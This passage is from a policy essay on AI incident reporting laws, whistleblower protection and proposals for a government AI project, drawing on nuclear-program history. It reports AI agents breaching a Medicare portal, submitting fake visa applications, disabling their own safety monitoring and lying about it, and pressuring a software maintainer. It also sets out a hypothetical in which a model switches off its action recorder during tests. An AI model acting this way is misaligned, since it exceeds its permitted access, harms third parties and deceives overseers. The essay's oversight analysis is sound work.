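Rickover's early work is a partial counterexample, because nobody had put a reactor in a submarine in the early 1950s. But he built a full prototype on land in Idaho before the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea. When a rival design cooled by liquid sodium leaked, he abandoned it and stayed with water-cooled reactors. Naval Reactors was safe while its technology was young partly because Rickover refused to use designs his engineers did not understand well. The Thresher was the first submarine of a new class, and Leveson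 reports that investigators thought the Navy's risk management had not kept up with what its submarines could do.

### Survivors among secret programs

People who write about safety choose the Navy's programs because they succeeded. Suppose 50 secret programs with ordinary habits each had a 5% chance of going fifty years without a disaster. On average, two or three would avoid disaster by luck, and experts would study them to learn what made them safe. Dulac and colleagues make a related complaint about the definition of a high-reliability organization. It counts the times an organization could have failed but didn't, so almost any organization that is still operating would qualify.

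Nobody seems to have counted secret programs and compared their accident rates, so it is impossible to say how unusual the Navy's are. The closest comparisons include several serious accidents and near misses. The US Army's SL-1, part of its own small reactor program, exploded in Idaho in January 1961 and killed three operators, apparently after one of them pulled a control rod too far out. The Soviet submarines, the Mayak plutonium plant and the American missile crews of 1962 were also secret, and each had serious accidents or near misses.

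Luck is still a poor explanation for SUBSAFE's record, because losses fell sharply after the Navy changed specific practices. Luck is harder to rule out for Naval Reactors, which had strict rules from the beginning, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

The Navy also controls most of the evidence about its safety record. It could hardly hide the loss of a submarine and its crew from the sailors' families, so its count of sinkings is probably reliable. Outsiders are much less able to check how many valves stuck, how many alarms sailors ignored, or how many test records were falsified.

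## How AI incidents are reported to governments and the public

The US Navy largely decides what outsiders learn about its reactors. Until recently, AI companies had similar freedom over what they disclosed about their accidents. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have passed or begun applying laws that require reports of the most serious accidents, and in October 2026 the White House told companies to report every incident involving their models. A government that took over frontier AI development would inherit a reporting system that is less than two years old and mostly untested.

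### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A company that develops a frontier model must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. The law covers four kinds of incident:

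1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A California State Assembly analysis describes these as risks that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

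Only the last of these can include a near miss. A model that broke into a hospital's computers and did no harm would probably not count unless it had also deceived its developer.

The reports can be brief, but they must give the date and nature of the incident and its connection to a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A rival laboratory that read one might learn that something had gone wrong but not why. It could not demand a copy, though, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the governor, legislators and the federal government. The public will get anonymized yearly summaries starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, so there is no official count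 of the reports yet.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains. The summaries matter because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries. This restriction protects trade secrets and security details, but it also means few people can notice patterns across companies.

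New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, depending on the harm. Most of the leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

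| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
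| EU code of practice | Serious security breach, such as stolen weights | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

All of these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents can still meet every deadline.

Under a state takeover, much of this reporting would no longer be required. American states generally cannot regulate the federal government without its consent, so a federally owned and run laboratory would not have to report to California or New York. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The position of a private company working for the Pentagon would be less certain, because it would still be subject to state law but might be forbidden to tell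 state officials about an incident.

### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 also gives some AI company employees protection that is, on paper, stronger than what Congress has given people in classified work. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

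Suppose the engineer with the 400 unanswered requests works for a large private company in San Francisco. She can report that the test was faulty, but showing "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk may be as hard as it would be under the laws for federal contractors. She has a better argument if the company has published the result, because SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The first announcement was an honest mistake, but if the directors repeat it after she has told them about the blanks, she can report a violation of the law, and that disclosure is protected.

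A colleague in sales who overheard the same conversation would not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would protect him if he reported lawbreaking, but not if he reported a danger that broke no law. New York relies on its general labor law, which protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the bloc's whistleblower directive has also covered people who report violations of the AI Act. No equivalent federal law covered staff at American AI companies when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to create one in May 2025.

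### What companies disclosed in 2026

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from companies that chose to publish them. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The number of published cases is a poor measure of the company's safety, just as error counts were for Edmondson's hospital units.

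In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions the breach alongside a large-scale hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated with one another.

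Anthropic had its own embarrassment that autumn. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

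| Incident | When it happened | When the affected government heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026, about three months later |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August 2026 | October 8, 2026, about five months after the first |

The two delays may have different causes. Anthropic said it discovered its incidents in late September, so it took months to notice them and perhaps two weeks to tell the State Department. The failure was mostly at the first step of the reporting chain. The Medicare dates alone do not show whether OpenAI was slow to notice or slow to report. A tighter deadline would help if companies are slow to report, but noticing incidents sooner would take better monitoring, which none of the deadlines above encourages.

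Monitoring can fail too. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. In most of the programs described earlier, the machinery could not interfere with the instruments that would reveal a fault. An AI laboratory has to allow for such interference, which is a reason to have several separate ways of detecting faults.

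OpenAI was candid in publishing an incident it could not explain, and it is unclear whether any law required it to. The false denial looks like the fourth kind of incident in SB 53, but it would qualify only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge that. The Medicare breach and the visa applications probably fell outside SB 53 because they caused no physical harm. Many of the most informative disclosures of 2026 were therefore probably voluntary, and a government, or a company under new management, could stop making them without breaking these laws.

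### A government institute reports on its own test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident during one of its tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. It published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and said that no harm had resulted.

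After admitting the event, the institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Other laboratories can use this kind of finding, so the report succeeded at the fifth step, sharing the lesson. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had its reputation for careful testing to protect, and Anthropic had the reputation of its model, so each had some reason to point out what the other left out.

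The institute was similarly open about a smaller mistake on December 1. It reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated company network, but disclosed that a setup error had given them extra access at the start, which weakened the headline result.

This is fairly good evidence that a state body can report honestly on itself, but weaker evidence about what a state AI project would do. The institute tests models that other people build, so an alarming result does not put its main product at risk. The July incident also reached a real project outside the institute, where others might have found it anyway, and nobody independent investigated the institute. A government that both built and tested frontier models could easily put its testers in the position of the Soviet nuclear regulator, which belonged to the same ministry as the reactor designers.

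### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

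Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. It relies partly on an accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

Its first action was a statement on October 9, the day Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents. The statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), says that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It adds that this is "not optional" and that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", but it names no penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies.

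The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force assigned Michael to build a system through which laboratories would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

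The next day three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. But on November 30 the Force was still considering how developers should share information about incidents, according to THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026). Companies had to report incidents immediately, but the October statement did not define an incident or specify the consequences for a company that failed to report one.

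### Faster reports or fewer reports

The Force could plausibly speed up reporting. Its order covers any incident involving a company's models, including events like the visa applications, which the California law probably leaves out. Its leaders include an intelligence chief and a consumer protection regulator, who can act on the reports. A central system could also pass one laboratory's lesson to the others. United Airlines had no way to share its lesson with other airlines before the TWA crash of 1974.

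The threat against delay could also help, but only if a company that reports promptly is better off than one that hides the incident. Suppose a model does something minor on a stranger's website and only its developer knows. Reporting the incident would do the company 40 points of harm through bad publicity, and being caught hiding it would do 200. Leaving aside any good the report would do, the company should report if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%. If officials publicly denounce companies that come forward, the harm from reporting might rise to 120 points and the threshold to 60%. If officials protect those companies, the harm might fall to 10 points and the threshold to 5%.

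Anthropic's experience fits the second situation better than the third. It told the government about incidents it had found itself, and the Force's public statement called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The Force announced no penalty, and it had reason to be annoyed about false visa applications. But another company reading the statement would see that Anthropic got no visible credit for coming forward, and that companies are expected to "fully cooperate" with law enforcement. Its lawyers may read that expectation as a reason to say as little as possible.

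The officials seem to have noticed the problem. In November the Force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which appeared on a news page run by a software vendor. Limiting liability would be a step toward the immunity that pilots get from aviation regulators. But the Force has no legal authority, so it can only urge agencies to act, and it cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. The Force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, when a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks was close to expiring (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)).

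The choice of a defense undersecretary to run the system may matter more than the penalties. Pilots report to NASA because NASA has no power over them. Michael's department buys AI from the companies that will report to him, and he negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. A company might reasonably wonder whether reporting an unreliable model would affect its next contract. But the Pentagon can protect sensitive reports from foreign spies better than a small civilian office could.

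Nobody has said how much of what Michael's system collects will become public. The Force did tell Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency" toward the public as well as the affected organizations, which is some evidence that it does not want to keep incidents quiet. The Pentagon's recent record is less encouraging. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November experts urged the Pentagon to publish more about its renamed AI office, as the office's predecessor had done. A presidential memo from June on military AI included a classified annex (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a government audit which found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of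 AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, too few to look into many incidents even if others report them honestly.

Legislators have proposed more specific rules for military AI. One proposal would create a way for Pentagon staff and contractors to report AI incidents, including events that "could foreseeably cause unintended harm", according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. That definition is better than California's in that it includes near misses. A U.S. Senate bill would apply to any company under contract to develop or provide a frontier model for the Pentagon, including contracts for training and testing. The bipartisan bill that Vincent described in October would combine reporting requirements with voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

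### Eleven hundred signatures

AI company staff can still disagree publicly in large numbers. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was public immediately, so the officials it addressed could not hold it back until after the decision was made, as happened with Szilard's petition in 1945.

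Many staff felt safe enough to sign the letter, but that is much weaker evidence that they would report a fault in their own company's model. The signers were asking for a government policy, not accusing an employer of anything, and some of their bosses agreed with at least part of it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Signing may therefore have been less risky than it looks. The letter also does not show how many people wanted to sign but were afraid to.

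On a classified project, the same people would have had to leave out any classified facts, and many would probably have asked a security office before signing anything. Their view that AI development was moving too fast would also have counted as a policy disagreement, which the whistleblower laws for classified work do not protect.

### Pressure on an American company

The American government has already punished one leading AI company, though no AI engineer appears to have faced prison for speaking up. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, and Anthropic sued. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and the related government ban, finding that Anthropic was likely to succeed in showing that officials had retaliated against it for publicly criticizing them. In April,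 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

Meanwhile, the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A government that tries to buy from a company it has labeled a security risk probably does not think the risk is very serious. This makes retaliation a more plausible explanation for the label, though officials may simply have disagreed with one another.

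A second confrontation, in June, was directly about safety. The administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns about vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the restriction. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the restriction and adopt an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. By July the British institute was testing Mythos 5, so the restriction had evidently eased at least partly.

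If the official's account is right, the government acted quickly on a warning, which Soviet ministries failed to do with the RBMK reactor. If Anthropic is right, officials shut down a product over a minor problem. Outsiders had little chance to judge, as the experts complained. Either way, AI companies learned that discussing a flaw with the government can end with a model offline, which gives them reason to fix flaws early but also to avoid discussing them.

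Anthropic reported the visa applications to the same government four months later, so this pressure did not stop it from disclosing them. But the State Department and the Philadelphia police had records of what the model had sent them, and a company is much less able to hide an incident that the victims can discover. There has been no comparable public test of whether Anthropic would report a fault known only to its own staff.

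The pressure could also reach individual staff. In a securities filing that autumn, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy might lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Companies list remote risks in such filings so that investors cannot sue them later, and the warning is not evidence that officials have done this to anyone. Still, such actions would be serious. The government approved 219 people for H-1B work visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. An H-1B worker who loses her job normally has 60 days to find another or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending that grace period. She therefore has more to lose by annoying her managers than an American colleague does.

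### Travel limits in China

Chinese officials have put more direct limits on individuals. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal confidential information or that foreign governments would detain them. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterward. The Information reported around the same time that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had handed over their passports and could not travel abroad freely. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two founders of Manus, an AI agent company, from leaving the country during a review of its sale to Meta.

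These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has not published a general rule that outsiders could check. The stated aims are to protect secrets and keep valuable companies in Chinese hands, not to stop anyone from reporting a fault. Other countries also restrict travel by people who know military secrets. The DeepSeek restrictions are unusual because they apply to employees of a private company that publishes much of its work and lets anyone download its models.

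Travel limits would still affect error reporting. An employee who believes her laboratory is ignoring a danger can usually resign and find work somewhere her former bosses cannot reach. Without a passport she can still resign, but she and her next employer remain under the same government. No public survey or accident file shows whether Chinese AI staff report fewer faults as a result.

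## Forecasts and designs for a government AI project

No government has yet taken over a leading AI laboratory, so arguments about whether that would be safe rely on forecasts and the record of older programs. The idea has become more politically mainstream. In June 2026 President Trump spoke warmly of a federal "partnership" with AI companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both outright ownership and government shareholding, mainly because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support.

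### A forecast and a proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast in June 2024. In "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, which would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

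Aschenbrenner argues that a single government project would be safer than competing companies, which have commercial reasons to rush. If the project had a lead over China, it could use some of that lead to delay a training run for three months when safety tests were ambiguous. He also argues that a company's precautions achieve little if a foreign government can steal the weights and run the model without those precautions, and he doubts that any company could prevent such a theft alone.

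The security he expects includes "extreme vetting", "constant monitoring" and "reduced freedom to leave". He does not explain the last phrase. It might mean that staff must wait a year before joining a competitor, which many employers already demand, or that nobody could resign, which would make the project coerced. He also admits he is not confident the government would be competent.

The forecast may be wrong. Governments buy steel, jet engines and computers from private firms and keep only the last few steps of weapons production secret. They could do the same with AI if it turns out to be more like electricity than a bomb.

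The US-China commission's 2024 proposal was more official but much less detailed. It called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, and it came with a "DX rating", the highest priority a defense order can have. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch.

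The recommendation set a goal of speed and included no safety tests or reporting rules. Contracts would leave researchers free to resign, which is an advantage. But the Hanford waste plant and the A-12 bomber were also contract projects, and the payment terms on both gave people a reason to play down bad news.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer a public, civilian program modeled on Apollo, with heavy investment in safety research. They think secret military development would destroy public trust. Their model would help most with sharing lessons, but it would not guarantee that managers acted on warnings. Apollo was itself public and civilian, and a fire killed three of its astronauts on the launch pad in 1967.

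### Training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the gap to grow as AI took over more of the research, because fewer people would need to know. A few dozen people would then judge whether the newest models were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of the first group's concerns to take seriously.

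He also expected company leaders to bring the president into the secret early, because a president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their safety arguments and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. He estimates that this openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Even a tenfold increase could help a lot. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a particular fault, a group of 30 has a 26% chance of finding it, and a group of 300 has a 95% chance. Real reviewers share methods and blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller, but even one new reader can matter a lot. In the A-12 case, Gary Christle's office saw the overrun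 almost as soon as it got the data.

The main objection is that outside access makes theft easier. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), says there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its secrets. Kokotajlo replies that China will probably learn most of what matters by spying anyway, and that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. His reply is a good argument for publishing safety cases, which would not help a rival much, but a weaker one for giving thousands of people access to the newest model.

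### Rivals and corner-cutting

A single project might reduce corner-cutting between rivals without ending it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging the Western projects would lead to less racing between them, "but maybe not a lot less". Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research, so merging them would leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

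Past programs support Forethought's doubts. Hussein Kamel made Iraqi scientists within a single state project compete by having them duplicate one another's work. The Hanford waste plant had no competitor, yet its managers pushed aside the engineer who threatened a milestone. A foreign rival can have the same effect as a domestic one. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

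Forethought adds that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought thinks centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate a US national project "low" for the risk of misuse and "high" for the risk of losing control of AI. They also rate today's lightly regulated companies "high" for loss of control, so in their judgment a national project's power to impose safeguards centrally would not be enough to lower that rating. These ratings are opinions, and both researchers favor an international halt.

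*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies run frontier training together with companies. Belfield thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology firms. It could also help error reporting, because reviewers from an allied government would not depend on the American president for their jobs.

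### Reporting triggers and a dissent panel

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 design, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, is the most detailed of these proposals on how bad news would reach the leadership. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals such as every quarter, whenever training reached a new level of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed one of an agreed list of dangerous capabilities. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping, so that a report would not automatically halt the project.

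The choice of compute threshold affects how often developers test their models. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, these rules would produce six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively.

Fixed triggers would have helped in some of the earlier cases, because an engineer who must report every quarter does not have to decide whether a worry is serious enough to bother her director. But Captain Elberfeld reported regularly on the A-12, and the cost he reported was well below his own analyst's figure. The design reduces this problem by sending reports to the board, an audit team and a separate risk team as well as to the project's leaders. Since a manager can soften a summary more easily than a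 file of results, the design would work better if each report included the original test data.

A list of dangerous capabilities can include only dangers that somebody has thought of beforehand. The staff at Oak Ridge could have followed a list of banned quantities perfectly without understanding what water did to uranium. Regular reports therefore need space for results that nobody can explain.

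Hastings-Woodhouse proposes handling dissent through a process modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. A panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. The dissenter could stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them, and could appeal the panel's decision.

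The surrogate is a useful idea, but like an anonymous hotline, it would protect people least on small, compartmented teams. The project could reduce this problem by giving reviewers from other teams routine access to results. Richard Shay's success with the Polaris missiles shows that formal dissent can force an expensive repair in a secret program, but he needed years, and an AI panel would probably have to decide within days or weeks.

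### Power to halt training

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of staff, however junior, stop a training run immediately. The staff member would contact a designated senior colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the staff member would have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the teams found the threat credible, they would report it to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume the run.

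Hastings-Woodhouse's main precedent is Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A rough calculation suggests that false alarms would waste little time. If a project had 1,000 staff and each wrongly halted training for an hour once every five years, it would lose 200 hours a year, or 2.3% of its time. A spy could abuse the power to halt training, so longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a weaker version in which staff could only request a halt, but a request might take too long if the danger were immediate.

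Any of three separate offices in the Navy's submarine safety program can hold up a submarine's certification, which is evidence that formal power to stop work can function in a secret program. In the 1968 Mayak accident, the radiation control supervisor had the authority to keep people out, but a colleague tricked him into leaving. An AI project would therefore need a physical or technical barrier as well as a rule.

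Toyota workers know that others often pull the cord to stop the line and are not penalized for it. If staff expect to be treated as Walter Tamosaitis was at Hanford, they will not use their power to halt work. The project could run scheduled drills, as well as unannounced ones in which the correct response is to halt, so that stopping becomes a normal part of the job.

### A board with binding authority

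In the Hastings-Woodhouse design, Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts that could approve or forbid the riskiest steps. The project would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a large model, training it further, using it internally, or giving it access to new systems. The board would need a supermajority to approve steps that might be irreversible.

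The historical argument for giving review bodies binding power is strong. The Manhattan Project's panel of four physicists and the board that investigated Tamosaitis's complaint could only advise, so officials could proceed despite an objection.

Legal authority would not make the board independent if the president could replace its members at will. Hastings-Woodhouse's closest model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members make binding rules. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Members of an AI board would know about Hanson's firing when they voted on a project the president wanted.

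The board would also have less evidence to work with than nuclear regulators do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask a reactor designer to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model, although physicists were able to calculate whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a convincing safety case for much more capable models may not be possible before developers are able to train them, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that created the project to win a race would have a strong incentive to lower the standard instead.

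### One result in four settings

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests of a new model. In four of them, the model finds the program that records its actions, switches it off, completes the task, and switches the program back on. The other 996 runs look normal, and the model's overall score is excellent.

In this example, the open company publishes its test methods and lets outsiders examine its models, but keeps the weights secret. The second company has willing staff but strictly compartmentalizes information. The state project is also secret, but it has reviewers with security clearances who do not answer to its director. The coerced project has the same secrecy rules as the second company, and its staff also fear prison.

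The pass rates below are illustrative guesses. Evidence from earlier programs supports some of the differences between the columns, but not the exact numbers.

| Step | Open company | Company under secrecy rules | State project with independent review | Coerced project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the four runs | 80% | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| That person tells a manager | 85% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
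| Managers pass it up | 80% | 75% | 85% | 40% |
| Leaders act | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Other laboratories learn of it | 70% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| **Chance that leaders act** | **33%** | **20%** | **36%** | **4%** |
| **Chance that the lesson also reaches others** | **23%** | **4%** | **18%** | **0.8%** |

At the open company, an engineer sees the gaps in the recordings and reports them on an internal forum. Her manager worries about the release date but knows that outside testers may find the same behavior next month. At the secretive company, the team that scores the tests cannot see the recordings, so someone has to ask for them. The engineer who asks is willing to speak up, but the few people who hear her are all working toward the same deadline.

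The state project has the best chance of action in the table because its reviewers receive the recordings automatically and can send them straight to the board. It does worse than the open company at sharing because it can tell only people with clearances. If its reviewers worked for the project's director, the chance of passing the result up might fall to 65% and the chance of action to 35%. Leaders would then act 14% of the time, less often than at the secretive company.

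In the coerced project, the engineer wonders whether the security service will accuse her of sabotaging the recorder. The behavior appeared in only four runs and nobody else has mentioned it, so she scores the test as a pass. In the table, the coerced project differs from the secretive company only in the chance that the engineer tells someone and the chance that the report is passed up, but the chance of action is four-fifths lower. Even if the coerced project's leaders acted on every report they received, they would act on only 8% of such results.

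The results for the open company and the reviewed state project are too close for the difference to mean much. For example, if outside researchers had a separate 20% chance of finding the behavior and forcing the company to respond, the company's chance of action would rise from 33% to 46%. The coerced project's last place is much more robust, because the rates at which people report problems and pass those reports up would have to rise a great deal to change it.

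Staff in a coerced AI project might, however, report a fault that users would soon discover, such as a model that writes broken code. Beria's physicists probably would have done the same. The project's models would therefore probably perform about as well as its leaders claimed, but its safety results would make them look safer than they were, especially for dangers that are rare or slow to appear. A secret project with free staff and truly independent reviewers should handle errors much better internally but still be slow to warn other laboratories.

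### Differences from earlier programs

AI researchers can leave more easily than almost anyone in the older programs could. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted by AI Frontiers, said that top engineers sent to rural North Dakota would leave for a startup. This gives them some bargaining power, as Tupolev had because the state could not replace him. A national project could remove much of that power by controlling the computing resources that frontier research needs, which would leave only less advanced work elsewhere. Foreign researchers would have even fewer choices. By one measure, nearly half of top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and many might fail a background check or fear losing their visas.

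Resignations also remove the people most willing to object. A project that lost its ten most candid researchers might become calmer and more dangerous.

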